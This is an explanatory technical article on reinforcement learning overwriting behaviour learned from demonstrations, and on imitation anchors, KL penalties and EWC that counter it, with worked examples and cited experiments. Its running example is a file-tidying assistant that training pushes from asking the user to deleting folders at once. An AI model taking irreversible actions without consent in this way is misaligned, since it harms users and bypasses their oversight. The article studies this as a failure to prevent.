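# Using weighted imitation to stop reinforcement learning from abandoning demonstrated behaviour

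## How reinforcement learning can drop what demonstrations taught

Reinforcement learning scores the actions a model tries and trains the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of language models, robots and game-playing programs often begin by collecting demonstrations of the behaviour they want (written responses or recorded sequences of states and actions) and training the model to reproduce them. They then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's behaviour further.

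Reinforcement learning can also erase some of the behaviour a model learned from demonstrations, because the reward usually measures only part of what they showed. Rare behaviours are most at risk, whether they appear in a small share of the demonstrations or only in states the model seldom reaches. One remedy is to keep training with an imitation loss alongside the reward, giving more weight to the better demonstrated actions.

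### Policies, returns and advantages

Suppose an assistant program that tidies a user's files has been trained on demonstrations. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, gives action a in state s the probability π(a|s). When the assistant reaches a folder it could delete, it asks the user first with probability 0.9 and deletes the folder at once with probability 0.1.

Each action may bring a reward. The return is the sum of rewards from some point onwards, with later rewards usually multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 with γ = 0.9 give a return of 0.81. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines V(s) as the expected, or average, return from state s under the policy, and Q(s,a) as the expected return if the model first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference,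 A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Suppose the assistant earns 1 for finishing the job and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Deleting at once always finishes the job, but asking first finishes it only 80% of the time, because some users never reply. If the assistant asks 90% of the time and deletes at once the other 10%, then V = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, so asking has an advantage of −0.02 and deleting has an advantage of +0.18. These values depend on the policy. If the assistant asked half the time, V would be 0.9 and the advantage of asking would be −0.1.

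In practice these expectations are unknown, so a critic, which is a learned model of expected return, estimates them. A common estimate of the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. If the critic assigns 0.8 to "waiting for the user's answer" and 0.82 to the present state, the estimated advantage of asking is −0.02, which is correct. If it wrongly assigns 0.9 to waiting, the estimate is +0.08 and training makes asking more common.

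The origin of the data matters too. On-policy data come from the policy under training. Off-policy data come from anything else: an older version of the policy, a person, a store of demonstrations. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the usual on-policy loss as

L_RL = −E[A(s,a) · log π(a|s)],

with the average taken over actions that the policy itself produces. An action the policy has stopped producing therefore drops out of the average. If the assistant asks only once in 100 times, then 200 on-policy visits to the deletion state contain two cases of asking on average, and about 13% of such batches contain none. A store of 200 demonstrations with 20 cases of asking still has 20, whatever the policy now does.

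### Imitation and the two directions of KL divergence

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to give demonstrated actions high probability, without using reward. Its loss for one demonstrated action is −log π(a|s). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the action has probability 0.9, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01, so it rises as the action becomes less likely. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) makes the same point about robot models, noting that cloning raises the probability of a recorded action however small it was before. Cloning's weakness, as Gammelli and colleagues explain, is that small errors accumulate when the policy runs and carry it into states that the demonstrator never visited, which the recordings don't cover. Reinforcement learning can correct this because it trains the policy on the states it reaches.

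The usual way to compare a whole policy with a reference is to measure the distance between their probability distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q). Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Forward KL, KL(reference‖policy), penalises a policy for dropping what the reference does, while reverse KL, KL(policy‖reference), penalises it for doing what the reference rarely does.

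In this example, the reference gives its usual reply 90% of the time and a clarifying question 10% of the time, while the policy's probability of asking the question falls. The table also shows how strongly each penalty pushes up the question's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. These values follow from the gradients in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026).

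| Policy's probability of the question | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.0047 |
| 0.000001 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.100 | 0.00001 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of asking the question approaches zero. Reverse KL levels off at 0.105, and its gradient shrinks to almost nothing because it contains that probability as a factor. The remaining 0.105 penalty comes from the surplus probability on the usual reply, since the dropped behaviour's own term is zero. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that under reverse KL a policy can collapse onto one behaviour "without penalty". If the two distributions are swapped, so that the policy asks 10% of the time and the reference almost never does,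 the values in the two KL columns also swap.

Cloning fits a model to data by likelihood, which minimises the forward KL from the data, so the model has to keep some probability on everything the data contain (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Reinforcement learning of language models mostly uses reverse KL (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). When training includes a reward, however, the distribution it aims at depends on the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty together, and with a weak penalty either direction of KL can aim at a concentrated distribution, according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

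### Three routes by which a behaviour disappears

Reinforcement learning can overwrite a demonstrated skill even when it never trains on the situations that need it. Suppose a car learns from recordings that include driving on ice, then trains by reinforcement only on dry roads. Its skill on ice can decay because the same network controls the car in both conditions. For example, let the log-odds of braking gently be θ on dry roads and θ + 2 on ice. After cloning, θ = 1, so the car brakes gently on ice with probability 0.95. Training on dry roads rewards brisk braking and lowers θ to −2, which reduces the probability on ice to 0.5. A lookup table with a separate entry for every state would not have this problem.

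Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, describe the same mechanism using two sets of states: CLOSE, which the model reaches from the start, and FAR, which it reaches only after doing well on CLOSE. They distinguish two ways a model can forget how to act in FAR. A robot may know how to pick up an object but not how to open a drawer, which it has to do first, and lose the picking skill while learning to open the drawer. Or a model trained to copy an expert may be slightly worse than the expert everywhere, so its early mistakes keep it out of FAR while training changes the network. A critic can also forget. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) describes networks that gradually overwrite values learned from demonstrations as new experience arrives, so the demonstrated behaviour may look worthless by the time the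 situation for it comes up.

Reinforcement learning can drop a demonstrated behaviour that the reward gives no credit for. The file assistant's demonstrations showed asking before an irreversible step, but the reward counts only finished jobs. In the example above, asking had an advantage of −0.02 and deleting had +0.18. Multiplied by their probabilities, these give average pushes of −0.018 and +0.018 on the two logits, so training steadily moves probability from asking to deleting. If every user replied, both advantages would be zero, and the reward would neither discourage asking nor preserve it. Training could then still overwrite the behaviour, or noise in the updates could erode it.

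Rewards of this kind are common. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether software agents know when to ask for help, notes that current training optimises task completion and human preference, and that neither penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Rewards can also come too late to help. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that in the dungeon game NetHack, solving the Sokoban puzzle level brings no immediate reward, so other strategies earn more reward in the short term, although skipping the puzzle hurts the agent later.

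**Crowding out.** Reinforcement learning can favour a common behaviour over a rare one even when both earn full reward. Suppose a tutoring program gives full answers with probability 0.5, hints with probability 0.1 and wrong replies with probability 0.4. Answers and hints both earn 1, and wrong replies earn 0. The average reward is 0.6, so answers and hints have the same advantage, 0.4. The gradient on each logit is probability times advantage, which is 0.20 for answers and 0.04 for hints, so answers become more likely relative to hints. Even if a hint earned 1.2, the gradients would be 0.19 for answers and 0.058 for hints, and hints would at first fall further behind.

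Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this rule and conclude that the objective itself causes collapse onto a few outcomes, so better exploration cannot fix it. Their argument holds only if some outcomes are worse than others, because if every reply earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and exact updates would change nothing. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates two effects. A correct response that starts out likely has a better chance of gaining probability, and it gains more when it does.

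Timing can have the same effect as frequency. *REI* (2026) trains models to propose improvements to recommender systems. It notes that changing the loss function raises the score quickly, while modelling several interests per user may gain less at first but more over continued work. Repeatedly rewarding quick gains concentrates the proposals on changes that produce them. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), adds that rigid hand-written rewards make such narrowing worse.

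This does not mean that reinforcement learning usually causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it preserves earlier abilities better than further supervised training does. They attribute this to on-policy data, meaning the model's own outputs, because training on them reweights things the model already does and so changes the model less. *Simple Recipe Works* also reports little forgetting when robot models learn one task after another by reinforcement learning. But both findings concern skills from other tasks. A rare behaviour within the task being trained competes directly for probability with whatever the reward favours, so good retention of other skills is weak evidence that the rare behaviour will survive.

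### The joint loss

An anchor is any loss term that pulls the policy back towards demonstrated behaviour during reinforcement learning. A policy anchor compares the policy with a frozen copy trained on the demonstrations. A data anchor uses the stored demonstrations themselves, and its general form is

L = L_RL + λ · E_D[w(s,a) · (−log π(a|s))].

The second term averages the cloning loss over demonstrated state-action pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by a weight w. It pushes a demonstrated action's logit up in proportion to λ · w · (1 − π(a|s)), so the push is near its maximum when the action's probability is near zero. The push from the reward, by contrast, shrinks as the action becomes less likely. This difference is the main reason to expect a data anchor to preserve rare behaviours.

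Developers still have to choose the demonstrations, the weights, the anchor strength and its schedule. The set of demonstrations D determines where the anchor acts, so without recordings of icy roads, the loss doesn't directly pull the policy towards careful driving on ice. The weights w may apply to single actions or to segments, which are contiguous parts of a demonstration that developers score as a unit. Uniform weights give plain cloning. The anchor strength λ sets how strongly the demonstrations pull on the policy relative to the reward, and λ = 0 gives plain reinforcement learning. The schedule may hold λ constant during training or lower it as the policy improves, but lowering λ also weakens the protection.

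The weights need care because they change what the policy imitates. If a behaviour makes up 10% of the demonstrations in some state and has three times the weight of the rest, the imitation term alone would train the policy to choose it 25% of the time. With a tenth of the others' weight, that falls to about 1%. Weights that rise with advantage can therefore undo the protection where the reward gives the behaviour no credit. For example, a critic trained on finished jobs rates asking below average, so the imitation term puts less weight on asking than on deleting wherever the demonstrations contain both.

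Weighted imitation is older than its use in language models. In 2007 Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published reward-weighted regression, which fits a policy to its own past actions and weights each by the exponential of its return. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) replaced the return with the advantage and reused data from earlier policies. Adding a term to the reinforcement objective to preserve earlier behaviour became prominent in 2022. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Video PreTraining, a model that learned Minecraft from recorded play, used a KL term to stay near its pretrained version. Amos cites InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following language model, for a reverse-KL penalty that many later methods share. In 2024 Wołczyk and colleagues added cloning on stored states to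 the reinforcement training of game and robot-arm policies. By 2026 Gammelli and colleagues' robotics textbook included advantage-weighted cloning, and *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* described the loss of earlier behaviours as a major difficulty for robot models that map camera images and instructions to movements.

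## Finding why a behaviour would be lost and choosing what to anchor to

Different anchors act in different states. A policy anchor applied only in states the policy currently visits does not directly protect a behaviour needed later in the task than the policy has reached. A data anchor protects only behaviour that someone recorded and kept in the dataset. Before choosing one, a developer needs to know which states require the behaviour and whether training will reach them before the behaviour is lost.

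### Diagnosing the loss before training

Suppose the demonstrations for the file-tidying assistant include restoring files from a backup after a failed move. A developer can run the cloned assistant 100 times from the usual start and count the runs that reach a failed move. They can also start it from 100 failed moves saved from the demonstrations and count how often it restores the files. If it restores them in 90 of the saved cases but only two of the usual runs reach a failed move, the assistant can restore files but will rarely do so during training, so training on everything else may overwrite the behaviour.

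Wołczyk and colleagues name two ways a policy can lose its skill in FAR states while it learns on CLOSE ones. In a *state coverage gap*, the pretrained policy performs well mostly on FAR and poorly on CLOSE. The assistant would have this gap if the developer put a login screen, which no demonstration shows, in front of the files. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the pretrained policy is a slightly faulty copy of one that works in the task, so it seldom gets beyond CLOSE. The two gaps differ in how well the clone does on CLOSE, and the choice of anchor depends largely on that.

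Cloning may also weaken the behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), a paper on pretraining policies for later reinforcement learning, defines a measure of this called demonstrator action coverage. A policy has coverage γ (not the discount factor here) if π(a|s) ≥ γ · π_demo(a|s) for every state and action, where π_demo is the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrators restore from backup 10% of the time in some state and the clone does so 2% of the time, γ is at most 0.2, and the clone may need five times as many samples as the demonstrators to try that action. A frozen copy of this clone would be a poor anchor for the behaviour because it would hold the policy near 2%, while the recorded actions would pull it towards 10%.

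The developer can check whether the reward gives the behaviour any credit by scoring matched runs with and without it, which visit counts can't show. In the earlier deletion example, more practice would only have made the assistant stop asking sooner. A behaviour that earns no credit needs protection even in states that the policy visits constantly.

A short trial of reinforcement learning without an anchor gives more direct evidence, provided the developer tests the policy on the saved states as it trains. Success rates are safer to track than action probabilities alone. In one robot experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues, the policy still gave high probability to some of the expert's actions on one stage after 100,000 steps, but its success rate there had already fallen to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting rises with the KL divergence between the trained and original policies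 on the new task, which a developer can measure without any old data. However, this divergence is an average, so losing a behaviour in one state in a thousand barely changes it.

How quickly a skill decays depends partly on what the network shares between early and late states. Wołczyk and colleagues show this with a toy agent that walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its input o is −c on the way out and c on the way back. It steps right with probability σ(w·o + b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Suppose an update makes stepping right more likely on the way out by adding −cg to w and g to b, for some small positive g. The score for stepping right on the way back then changes by g(1 − c²). With c = 0.5 it rises by 0.75g, so learning to fetch the apple makes the agent worse at returning. With c = 2 it falls by 3g, so the update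 makes the agent better at returning. In their experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent then seldom reached the return leg early in training.

The order of the skills also matters. When the researchers put the stages that a robot already knew at the start of its task, plain fine-tuning caused no forgetting and did as well as the anchored versions, or slightly better. A behaviour that the task needs from the first step, and that the reward reinforces, may therefore need no anchor. With the known stages last, the researchers measured forward transfer, which is 1 for a policy that succeeds from the outset and 0 for one that learns no faster than a new network. On one known stage, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 when one unfamiliar stage came first and 0.00 when four did, while a data anchor scored 0.93 and 0.97 in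 the same two cases.

### What each anchor stores and which states it protects

The standard example of a policy anchor is kickstarting, which Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced as a way to train new agents faster with help from old ones. A frozen teacher policy π_T guides a student policy π through an extra loss:

L = L_RL + λ · E_{s∼π}[H(π_T(·|s), π(·|s))].

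Here H(p,q) = −Σ p·log q is the cross-entropy, and the average is over states the student visits. Cross-entropy equals the forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), plus the teacher's entropy. Training cannot change the teacher's entropy, so the cross-entropy and the forward KL have the same gradient in each state. On a suite of 30 tasks in 3D worlds, a large student with a small teacher scored 56.9 and the teacher scored 39.7, where 100 is human level. With several specialist teachers, the student matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and finished 42% higher. The method did not aim to keep the teacher's habits, and in the single-teacher run λ fell to almost nothing after two billion steps while the student kept improving by itself.

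Kickstarting needs a frozen copy of the policy and one extra pass through it for every training state, but no stored demonstrations. It protects behaviour only in the states the student visits, so a skill needed late in the task may decay before the student reaches the states where it is used.

A data anchor starts protecting its stored states at the first update, whether or not the policy visits them. The version that Wołczyk and colleagues tested stores states together with the pretrained policy's action probabilities and minimises KL(pretrained‖policy) on those states. Because its targets come from the pretrained policy rather than the recorded actions, it also preserves that policy's mistakes. For off-policy algorithms, the researchers also tried a simpler method called episodic memory, which permanently keeps old experience in the replay buffer the algorithm trains on. The old experience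 took up 10,000 of the buffer's 100,000 places.

The store can be small. In the robot task, 100 samples were enough to retain the skills, though performance fell further at the start of training than with a larger store. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that when large robot models learned new tasks by imitation, replaying 2% of the earlier training data was often enough to prevent any forgetting.

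A random 2% is a poor choice for rare behaviours, however. If a behaviour appears in 10 of 1,000 demonstrations, a random sample of 20 misses it about 82% of the time, so the developer should deliberately include demonstrations that contain it. Small stores have another weakness, which *Beyond Expert Replay* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observed in robot models that learn a series of instructions. With few stored frames, many responses to old instructions had no direct supervision, and an old instruction could trigger a competing goal that the robot had learned later.

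Developers sometimes have to delete demonstrations for privacy, licensing or storage reasons. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) pretrained simulated robots on recorded data, deleted the data, and then trained further by reinforcement. Continued cloning no longer preserved the pretrained behaviour, because the only data left came from the agent's own recent actions. Success ended at 40% on a task with two cubes and at 19% on one where a four-legged robot moves a ball. Making the cloning loss ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. When they instead froze the cloned model when the data was deleted and let the critic keep learning, success reached 85% and 71% on the same tasks.

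Freezing worked only if the cloned model could represent several separate ways to act in one state. Performance collapsed when the model used a single bell curve over actions. This matters for rare behaviours because a single bell curve has only one peak. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left nine times in ten and on the right once, the curve cannot represent the right-hand route as a separate choice.

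Parameter penalties protect the network's numbers and leave its outputs free to change. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After a network has learned task A, EWC trains it on task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θ*ᵢ is its value after task A, and Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sharply the loss on task A rises when that parameter moves. The penalty acts like a spring tying each parameter to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for parameters that matter more. Moving a parameter by 0.5 adds 1.25λ to the loss if its F is 10, but only 0.0125λ if its F is 0.1. The researchers derive the formula from Bayes' rule by treating what was learned from task A as a prior belief about the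 parameters and approximating that belief with a bell curve centred on θ*.

EWC needs to penalise changes to some parameters more than others. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every parameter the same penalty on a series of digit-recognition tasks, the network remembered more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from human level as 1 and capping it there. Agents trained without EWC never scored above 1 in total, while agents with EWC learned to play several games.

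EWC stores two numbers per parameter and needs neither old data nor extra passes through a frozen network, so it takes the least compute of these methods. It protects old states only indirectly, through F values averaged over the data used to compute them, and this averaging gives little weight to rare behaviours. Suppose one parameter has a squared gradient of 1 in the 1% of states where a rare behaviour occurs and 0 elsewhere, so its F is 0.01. A second parameter with a squared gradient of 0.1 in every state has an F of 0.1. EWC penalises changes to the second parameter ten times more strongly, even though the rare behaviour may depend entirely on the first.

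### Experiments in NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot task

Wołczyk and colleagues compared these methods in three environments. The hardest was NetHack, which generates new dungeon levels for every game. Their pretrained policy was cloned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based bot, and scored a little over 5,000 points with the one character they tested. AutoAscend explores deep into the dungeon, but its clone rarely left the first level, so this is an imperfect cloning gap. They trained the clone further with reinforcement learning and evaluated the final policies over 1,000 games.

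| Training | Mean score | Mean dungeon level | Sokoban progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning with a data anchor | 7,610 | 1.70 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 | 0.04 |

Plain reinforcement learning destroyed most of what the clone could do and left it slightly worse than a network trained from scratch. EWC reduced the damage, but the policy still finished below its starting score. Kickstarting doubled the starting score, which set a record for neural networks in 2024. Language-model agents have since scored higher. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, playing through a controller program, scored 25,822 in one game. One game in a very different set-up can't be compared fairly with an average over 1,000 games, but 10,000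 points no longer represents the best AI can do in NetHack.

The other two environments had state coverage gaps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms full of traps, an agent pretrained only from Room 7 onwards then had to play from Room 1. It needed about 20 million steps to get back to Room 7. With plain fine-tuning, the agent lost much of its ability in Room 7 during that time and never returned to the pretrained level. The data anchor and EWC both kept success in Room 7 close to that of the pretrained agent, and the data anchor also gave the best overall score. When pretraining began from Room 14 instead, the data anchor failed to prevent the early drop, although the final score was still higher than with plain fine-tuning.

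In the robot task, a simulated arm had to complete four stages in order: hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a bolt out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do only the last two, which it did perfectly. Plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training a new network. With the data anchor, the robot finished all four stages 80% of the time, which would require about 95% success at each stage if the stages were equally hard. Episodic memory did next best, followed by EWC.

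Wołczyk and colleagues say kickstarting failed completely in both of these environments, so they give no figures for it. The pretrained robot policy had never trained on the hammer stage, so the action probabilities it produced there were meaningless. Kickstarting pulled the student towards those probabilities in the states where it had to learn something new. The data anchor stored only states from the last two stages, so the robot could learn the hammer stage while it rehearsed what it already knew.

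### The Sokoban puzzle

Solving Sokoban, a puzzle within NetHack, is the clearest case of a rare behaviour in these experiments. The player pushes boulders into pits to unlock equipment for the rest of the game, but gets no immediate reward, and reaches the puzzle only after getting some way into the dungeon. Reinforcement learning is more likely to lose the behaviour because it is rarely practised and not immediately rewarded.

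To measure skill at Sokoban separately from the ability to reach it, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the moment AutoAscend first entered Sokoban and started each policy from there. The policy trained with plain fine-tuning forgot how to solve the puzzle. The kickstarted policy had difficulty keeping the skill because its own games contained no Sokoban levels early in training, so the loss could not compare student and teacher on them. The data anchor used AutoAscend's games, which contain the puzzle, so the policy kept training on the solution throughout.

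Kickstarting still had the best total score. Early in NetHack, points come mainly from killing monsters and reaching new levels. The clone already imitated the expert fairly well in the states where this happens, so its guidance helped where the agent was earning points. The data anchor preserved the agent's Sokoban skill, but this did not help its score, because in full games the agent reached only level 1.7 on average and made no measurable progress in Sokoban.

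The two methods differed in how strongly the anchor was weighted as well as where it acted. Kickstarting used a coefficient of 0.5 that was lowered during training, while the data anchor used a constant 2.0, so part of the 3,000-point difference may come from kickstarting's looser constraint. The tests on saved games are better evidence about Sokoban, because the puzzle's absence from the agent's early games directly explains the result. A developer who looked only at total score would have chosen kickstarting without noticing that the agent was losing the ability to solve the puzzle.

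### Policy anchors in Minecraft and driving

In an earlier case, a policy anchor protected skills that the agent had not yet used. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent on about 70,000 hours of recorded play, then rewarded it for collecting the items leading to a diamond pickaxe, which takes proficient players more than 20 minutes to make. The researchers added the anchor, a KL penalty, because they expected the agent to lose later skills while it was still learning to chop wood. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes and the agent collected only early items such as planks and crafting tables. With it, the agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of ten-minute episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

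This differs from the Sokoban result because the pretrained Minecraft policy already played the early game sensibly, so the penalty did not hold it to bad behaviour there. Keeping the network's outputs steady in early states probably also limited how far they drifted in later states. That indirect protection depends on what the early and later states have in common, and it cannot supply a skill the policy barely had. When the researchers skipped an extra round of cloning on early-game videos, the agent learned to build furnaces but never to smelt iron in them. They think the pretrained policy gave smelting too low a probability, even when the agent had the materials.

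In driving, a policy anchor can work with very little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained cars by self-play, in which one policy controls every road user in a simulator. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Such a policy can learn to drive effectively but in ways that other drivers would not expect. The researchers therefore cloned 30 minutes of human driving (200 nine-second recordings) and froze the clone. They then trained a new policy for 20 billion steps, with a penalty of 0.075 · KL(clone‖policy) in the states it visited.

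The researchers tested the cars among replayed recordings of human road users. The anchor cut collisions that were the car's own fault from 2.1% to 0.7% of runs, but events in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The share of runs that reached the destination with neither kind of failure barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. The anchor mostly changed how the cars failed, and the new failures were less dangerous to other road users. Among at-fault collisions, the share in which the impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The researchers also saw the anchored cars keep longer distances and give way at junctions. These cars took an average of 64 steps to finish a run, compared with 38 without the anchor.

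The clone drove badly, completing only 37% of test scenes without incident. It was still a useful anchor because the policy learned to avoid crashes from the reward and needed the clone only to show which of many workable driving styles people use. Anchoring to a clone trained on 30 hours of driving only reduced off-road events to 1.1%, so poor guidance from the smaller sample might explain only some of the extra events.

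The study is good evidence about common conventions, such as speed, spacing and giving way, which appear in almost any half hour of driving. It is weaker evidence about preserving behaviour, because the policy was trained from scratch and had no human behaviour to lose. It also does not test rare manoeuvres. If a manoeuvre occurs in one scene in a thousand, a sample of 200 scenes has only an 18% chance of containing it. The at-fault rate was similar with 3 hours of driving data (0.6%) and 30 hours (0.8%), but ordinary traffic dominates this measure, so it would not show whether the extra data had added unusual manoeuvres.

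Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed those of other road users most often. In these scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 4.9% without the anchor and 2.6% with the 30-minute anchor, a reduction of about half, compared with two-thirds in the ordinary scenes. These scenes are hard, but the researchers did not sort them by manoeuvre, so the result does not show whether the cars could still, for example, pull over for an ambulance.

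### Choosing between data and policy anchors

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* compares the policy anchor with the data anchor in a robot model that follows written instructions. After a million steps, the policy anchor gave 93% success in familiar scenes and 77% in altered ones, and the data anchor gave 91% and 74%. Plain reinforcement learning gave 75% and 64%. The researchers suggest that a frozen policy's full set of probabilities carries more information than a single recorded action, and that cloning fixed recordings may limit the robot in states the recordings do not cover.

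With only one or two training runs per method, differences of two or three points are inconclusive. The experiment also measures learning speed more than preservation, because the policy did not start from the clone and the researchers switched both anchors off after 300,000 steps. Average success also would not reveal the loss of a rare behaviour.

Data anchors and policy anchors each have a further weakness. Training on narrow recordings can itself cause forgetting. In *VLA-OPD* (2026), robot models trained only on recordings of some tasks lost much of their ability on others, while training on the robot's own states largely avoided this. That study did not combine cloning with reinforcement learning, but its result is a reason to check other skills when a data anchor is strong and its recordings are narrow. For policy anchors, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves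 that a KL penalty weak enough to allow large improvement may not pull the policy back strongly until the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate entry for every response, so sampling noise and interference are not the cause. Choosing an anchor therefore does not settle how strong the penalty must be or which direction of KL suits a rare behaviour.

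A developer can also use both. Chen and colleagues replayed stored expert frames and added a term that preserves the robot's responses to old instructions. Adding the term raised success and reduced forgetting without extra expert data. For a case like Sokoban, the equivalent would be to combine a policy anchor for ordinary play with stored states from the puzzle, which Wołczyk and colleagues left to future work.

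| Diagnosis | Suitable anchor |
|---|---|
| The task needs the behaviour from the start, the clone performs it, and the reward credits it | Possibly none, but test the behaviour during training |
| The clone acts sensibly in early states but seldom reaches later ones | Policy anchor on visited states, plus stored states for any rare late skill |
| The clone has the later skill but has never learned the early states | Data anchor on the later states only |
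| The clone gives the behaviour much less probability than the demonstrators did | Data anchor on the recorded actions, or more cloning first |
| The reward gives the behaviour no credit | Data anchor on recordings of it, with weights that do not depend on that reward alone |
| The developer must delete the demonstrations | Frozen copy of the clone, or EWC with its F values computed before deletion |

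## Scoring the segments of a demonstration

Demonstrations contain mistakes, pauses and repeated attempts as well as good work, and a data anchor with uniform weights pulls the policy towards all of them equally. If a person drops a cup and picks it up again, plain cloning trains a robot to do both. Deleting the recording would remove the mistake, but also one of the few examples of how to recover from one. Developers can instead score each segment and use the scores to set the weights w in the joint loss.

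### Three sources of a score

Suppose one of the file assistant's demonstrations has four segments of equal length. The demonstrator lists the files, moves them to the wrong folder, restores them from a backup, and moves them to the right folder, which earns a reward of 1.

The simplest score is the return that followed a segment. It needs no extra model, but here it is 1 for all four segments, so the mistake gets the same score as the recovery.

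Returns are more informative when a developer compares several recordings of the same task. *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on controllers for language-model agents, weights whole recordings this way, giving more weight to behaviours that are more common in better recordings. Comparing within a task matters for behaviours that appear mostly in hard tasks. Suppose agents check their work only on hard tasks, where checking raises success from 20% to 40%, and succeed on 90% of easy tasks without checking. If most tasks are easy, a comparison across all tasks would make recordings with checks look worse, even though checking helps on the hard ones.

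A critic trained on the data can score segments within one recording by computing the usual advantage estimate (reward plus change in value) over a whole segment instead of a single step. This fails if the reward only marks final success and every demonstration succeeds, because the critic then learns a value of 1 everywhere and the scores don't separate good segments from bad ones.

The third source is a model trained to predict task progress, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The score is the change in predicted progress over the segment. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on annotated stages of a task. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained one whose value falls before a correction and rises after it, using a method called retry-supervised value learning. The table shows illustrative scores for the four segments.

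| Segment | Return that followed | Change in critic's value, plus reward | Change in stage-based progress | Change in retry-supervised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the files | 1 | +0.02 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Moves them to the wrong folder | 1 | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Restores them from backup | 1 | +0.42 | +0.20 | +0.65 |
| Moves them to the right folder | 1 | +0.18 | +0.70 | +0.25 |

The critic's values for the first four segment boundaries are 0.80, 0.82, 0.40 and 0.82. Restoring the files scores highly because it brings the chance of success back to where it was. The stage-based scores depend on the model detecting the setback. A model that only tracked elapsed time would give every segment +0.25, including the mistake.

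### Turning progress into a weight

Elapsed time is a poor label for progress because people work at different speeds. Chen and colleagues found that, labelled this way, a fully flattened T-shirt could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. They had annotators mark where each stage of folding began and ended, then gave each stage a share of progress equal to its average share of the time. Picking up the shirt and moving it to the centre each took 5% of the time on average, and flattening took 25%. A frame halfway through flattening therefore gets a label of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.225, however long that demonstrator took.

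The researchers trained a model to predict the stage from video and joint positions, and then the progress within that stage. They left recordings with serious mistakes out of the training data, so they added clips with some frames played backwards as examples of lost progress. The model correctly sorted 35 of 36 robot runs into successes, partial successes and failures. Trained without the reversed frames, it sorted 30 correctly because it missed some failures and setbacks.

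The procedure for weighting the demonstrations is:

1. Predict progress at the start and end of a chunk of 25 actions, which lasts just under a second, and take the difference d.
2. Track the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these differences over the data.
3. Compute (d − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ and clip the result to between 0 and 1.
4. Replace the weight with 0 if d is negative, or with 1 if d is above a threshold κ.
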